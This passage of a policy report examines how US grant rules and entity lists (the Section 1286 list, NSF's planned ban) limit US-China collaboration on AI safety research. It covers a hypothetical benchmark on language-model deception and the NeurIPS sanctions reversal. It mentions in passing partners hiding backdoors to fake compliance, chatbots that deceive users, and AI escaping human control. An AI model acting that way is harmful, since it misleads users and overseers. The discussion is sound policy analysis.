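| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Released a 2024 report on AI safety as a global public good | Added to the Section 1286 list in July 2026 |
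| Concordia AI | Reports and safety forums | Not on the Section 1286 list, July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Signed a Chinese set of AI safety commitments | Added to the Section 1260H list in June 2026 |

An institution missing from the Section 1286 list may still be on another, as BAAI is, so a laboratory has to check every list. UC Irvine (2025) gives the date for the Tsinghua center, Singer and colleagues report BAAI's listing, and The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* reports Alibaba's.

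It is unclear whether the Pentagon's list covers the Institute of Automation. The entry reads "Chinese Academy of Sciences and select affiliates" and then names ten affiliates. These include the Shenyang Institute of Automation, a different body, but not the Institute of Automation. The entry could still mean that the whole academy is listed. An American who wants to work with Zeng should ask the funder how it interprets the entry.

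Tsinghua's security center is listed, but the university as a whole is not. Under NSF's planned ban, a federally funded scientist could do joint research with Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, but not with the security center. A professor with posts at both would probably count as an employee of a listed institution.

A search can also go out of date quickly. On 14 July 2026, the Chinese medical news site 丁香园 reported in *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026) that it had not found Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan or Shanghai Jiao Tong listed as whole universities. The Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong that same month.

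#### What a listing changes for the dialogues

Brookings and its Tsinghua partner updated their glossary in January 2026, at least six months after the Tsinghua center was listed. The listing does not forbid this collaboration, because it restricts what the Department of War may fund, and private foundations pay for the dialogue. But the department also warns researchers that collaborating with anyone affiliated with a listed institution "constitutes a compliance risk" and may hurt their eligibility for federal funding. It does not limit the warning to federally funded work or make an exception for policy talks. An American scientist who hopes to win the department's grants might reasonably decide to skip the next round of the dialogue.

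Fudan's listing also affects workshops. Its March workshop could have qualified for the CHIPS and Science Act's protection of open scientific exchange. A second workshop with the same speakers and topics would not, because the protection excludes events run by institutions on the Section 1286 list. Without the protection, an agency has more freedom to object to a workshop, though the loss does not itself make the workshop illegal.

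### Which topics could rivals share?

Grant restrictions mostly depend on who the partner is, but Bucknall and colleagues consider which research topics would be safe to share with a rival. The 22 authors include Saad Siddiqui and Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum and Sören Mindermann of Mila, a Canadian AI institute.

They group the dangers into three kinds. Joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities, either for everyone or mainly for the rival. It could expose sensitive information, for example about weapons or the weaknesses of a power grid. It could also give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software. They then assess four areas of research for these dangers.

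| Area | Dangerous capabilities | Sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms: ways to check claims about an AI system | Mostly low, though some methods could reveal new properties of a model | A concern if the work requires details of chips or data centers | A partner could hide a backdoor and fake compliance |
| Protocols: shared procedures and standards | Minimal if both sides already know the material | Low if they avoid national security topics | No direct access to AI systems, but a country could push standards that favor itself |
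| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | General tools could also help build stronger models | A concern if it builds on sensitive national systems | A partner could misuse computing power or insert a backdoor |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model could help a rival | High for cyberattacks, low for false or biased content | Low for a shared set of questions, higher for joint testing of a private model |

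Verification is well suited to joint research because it can be limited to claims that both sides have already made. If a Chinese company says it trained a model with a certain amount of computing power, a method for checking that number would not show anyone how to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. They suggest developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

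Protocols are well suited to cooperation because writing them mostly means recording what is already known. The two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to report, and who should receive the report. Neither would have to give the other access to its models.

This ranking seems reasonable, but it reflects the team's judgment. The team did not measure how often these harms occur or compare the benefits, and the safest kinds of verification may not be the most useful. A treaty on AI would probably require inspections of chips and data centers, where sensitive information is most likely to leak. Mathematical proofs that a language model meets a safety specification would reveal less, but the team considers current methods badly inadequate for such models. Siddiqui and McGurk work for an organization that convenes talks with China, so they have an interest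 in finding topics that are safe to discuss.

### The case for more caution

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) starts from a similar idea, that a country may want its rival's technology to be safer out of self-interest. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. But RAND suggests that with AI it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and focus on risk management and incident reporting. RAND therefore agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols but is more cautious about joint technical research, which would include most work on verification.

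The main reason for caution is that safety research can make AI more capable. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This can make a model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model more useful, and a rival could apply the same method to a military system. Early permissive action links didn't pose this problem because they were simple enough to explain without revealing how nuclear weapons worked.

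A civilian partner may also have military ties. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, reports that a national laboratory in Shanghai Jiao Tong's materials science school worked on hypersonic weapons. At least five of the university's schools hold licenses for military-quality research and products. Fudan's microelectronics school lists "military-civil fusion", China's policy of linking civilian and military research, among its goals. One CnAISDA member, an industrial research center under a Chinese ministry, says it provides testing services for the military industry.

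This is good evidence that parts of these universities help the Chinese military. It is weaker evidence against a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong who tests whether chatbots lie, since nothing connects that work to the hypersonics laboratory. Supporters of listing whole universities can reply that an American partner cannot see who inside the university gets the results. This is a fair concern about unpublished methods and code, but it matters much less for a test both sides plan to put online.

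The Department of War says all 130 institutions on the list "have been confirmed" to engage in activities that make the misappropriation of US-funded research more likely. But the list gives only names and countries, so a reader can't tell whether the Tsinghua center is there because of its AI dialogue, its other work or the people it employs.

Finally, China might gain more from collaboration than the United States. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and Bucknall and colleagues write that such ventures significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry. But in 2015 the same laboratory produced deep residual networks, a way of building neural networks that advanced the whole field, including in the United States. This example suggests that both countries can gain a lot, although it does not show which gained more. The comparison is even harder for safety research,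 because Americans also benefit if a Chinese model becomes less likely to help a terrorist or escape human control.

### One benchmark with a partner in China

Suppose the senior scientist at the fifteen-person California laboratory holds a three-year NSF award to study how language models deceive their users. She wants to build a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, with a Chinese university. Her team would write 2,000 questions in English, the partner would write 2,000 in Mandarin, and both would publish everything.

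By the standards of Bucknall and colleagues, this is a fairly safe evaluation project. A shared set of questions gives neither side access to the other's models, and testing a model for false statements reveals no military secrets. The project would be riskier if the teams also exchanged unpublished techniques for getting the best performance from a model. NSF's planned ban does not distinguish between the two versions.

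| | Shanghai Jiao Tong, with NSF money | Tsinghua's computer science department, with NSF money | Shanghai Jiao Tong, with private money only |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026, before NSF's ban takes effect | No formal prohibition, but she should ask NSF | Allowed, with the usual disclosures | Allowed, with the usual disclosures |
| Once NSF's ban takes effect | Prohibited | Allowed if nobody involved works for a listed institution | Allowed if she has no post at the university and gets no research support from it |
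| If the proposed ban across all federal grants also takes effect | Prohibited | Prohibited without an exception, because the Chinese state runs Tsinghua | Allowed, if no federal money pays for any of it |

With the listed partner, it would not help if Shanghai Jiao Tong paid for the Mandarin half itself, because the benchmark would still be joint research and NSF would still be paying for her part.

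A Tsinghua partner who also has a post at BAAI or the university's security center would be a problem from the beginning, and she has to keep checking after the project starts because people change jobs. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* warns that the ban would cover a former colleague who joins a listed institution, even if the joint project began earlier. If a Tsinghua researcher moved to Fudan in the second year, she would have to stop working with him on the benchmark, even if his work stayed the same.

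#### Where NSF's limits follow her into private work

Now suppose a foundation pays $90,000 for the benchmark, sending $50,000 to California and $40,000 directly to Shanghai Jiao Tong. The project uses no NSF money, staff time or equipment.

NSF's ban on collaboration would not apply, but its limits on appointments and outside support would. These limits last as long as the NSF award does, according to UVic's *NSF Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026). She could therefore break NSF's rules through a privately funded project in several ordinary ways.

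The university might offer her an unpaid visiting professorship, perhaps to make it easier to give her an office and a library card. She would have to decline, because the University of Rochester expects the ban to cover unpaid, part-time and visiting posts. It would not matter that she planned to give up the title when the benchmark was finished.

Help from the university is harder to classify. Suppose it lends her two students for the summer, and she supervises their work, which is worth $20,000. On NSF's current disclosure forms, their work would count as an in-kind contribution. If NSF uses the same test for its ban, it would be prohibited research support. Free use of the university's computers could cause the same problem.

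The rules are less clear if the students stay in Shanghai and write the Mandarin questions there. The university would be paying for its own half of a joint project, which is not obviously support for her. But she would benefit from the work, and NSF has not said when such a benefit counts as support. The safest arrangement is a written agreement that the foundation pays for both halves and that the university gives her no money, staff or equipment.

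She could also let a colleague run the benchmark. The limits on posts and outside support apply to senior/key personnel, so an engineer not listed in that role on the NSF proposal could apparently accept the visiting title. But in a fifteen-person laboratory, the people with enough experience to lead such a project are probably already named on the award.

NSF could still change these terms. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported on 4 December that NSF had dropped some of its most controversial grantmaking proposals, but that research groups were still asking it to revise its research security policies.

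### The NeurIPS reversal

Lists can also affect scientists without federal grants. On 23 March 2026, the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, published a handbook that linked to a broad US database of sanctioned organizations. NeurIPS had said it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions and trade restrictions. The Wire China reports that this would have shut out companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, along with their collaborators.

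NeurIPS reversed the decision four days later and apologized. The San Diego foundation that runs the conference said it had meant to use only a sanctions list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and blamed poor communication with its lawyers.

By then, Chinese scientific bodies had called for a boycott and withdrawn travel funding. The China Association for Science and Technology kept its position after the apology and said it would not count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when assessing scientists. Some researchers turned down invitations to help with peer review. One scientist who had helped run earlier conferences said many of his peers would not submit papers, for fear of hurting their careers in China.

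The dispute could damage the field, because China had just overtaken the United States in the number of papers at the conference, and Tsinghua had replaced Google as the top contributor. If Chinese scientists publish at home instead, Americans will have fewer chances to learn about their safety work, including through conversations that no grant rule forbids.

NeurIPS mistakenly used lists more broadly than the law required, and NSF plans to do so deliberately. The reaction in China suggests that a broad ban could also end cooperation that it would allow.

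### Talks between the governments

Official talks on AI have been irregular. The US and Chinese governments held a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue then stopped and had not resumed when Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* called for the governments to open official channels on AI risks and share limited information about safety incidents.

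After a later summit in September 2026, the United States announced a new dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The channel is close to what RAND had suggested and fits the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues considered relatively safe.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks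 included this agreement.

These talks might eventually create demand for joint research, since an incident channel works better if both countries define an incident the same way. But the talks do not change grant terms. NSF is preparing to stop scientists from using its money to study AI risks with someone at Fudan, even though American officials can discuss the same risks with China.

### Does any rule exempt safety research?

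None of the US grant rules exempts AI safety research. According to Ohio State University and the University of Victoria, NSF's planned ban depends on who the partner is, with no exception for the purpose of the work. The Pentagon's list includes a center whose best-known AI project is a dialogue about reducing risks.

A few provisions could still help in individual cases. The SIRA Act, if Congress passed it, would allow waivers for essential collaborations that have no reasonable alternative. A project developing checks that both countries trust might qualify, because neither country could develop them alone. The benchmark probably would not, since the laboratory could hire Mandarin speakers in California.

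Under the proposed ban across all federal grants, even work on protocols might not get an exception, because an official would have to find that it posed no risk to national security. Bucknall and colleagues describe the risks of such work as small, not zero.

A general exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse. Researchers can claim that many projects make AI safer, including ones that mainly make it more capable, and a listed university could relabel its work to qualify. A narrower exemption could cover openly published research on verification, incident reporting and shared standards, and exclude any exchange of unpublished models or code. This would remove much of the risk that worries RAND. But NSF would need to keep some of the case-by-case review that its ban is meant to replace, to decide whether each project met the conditions.
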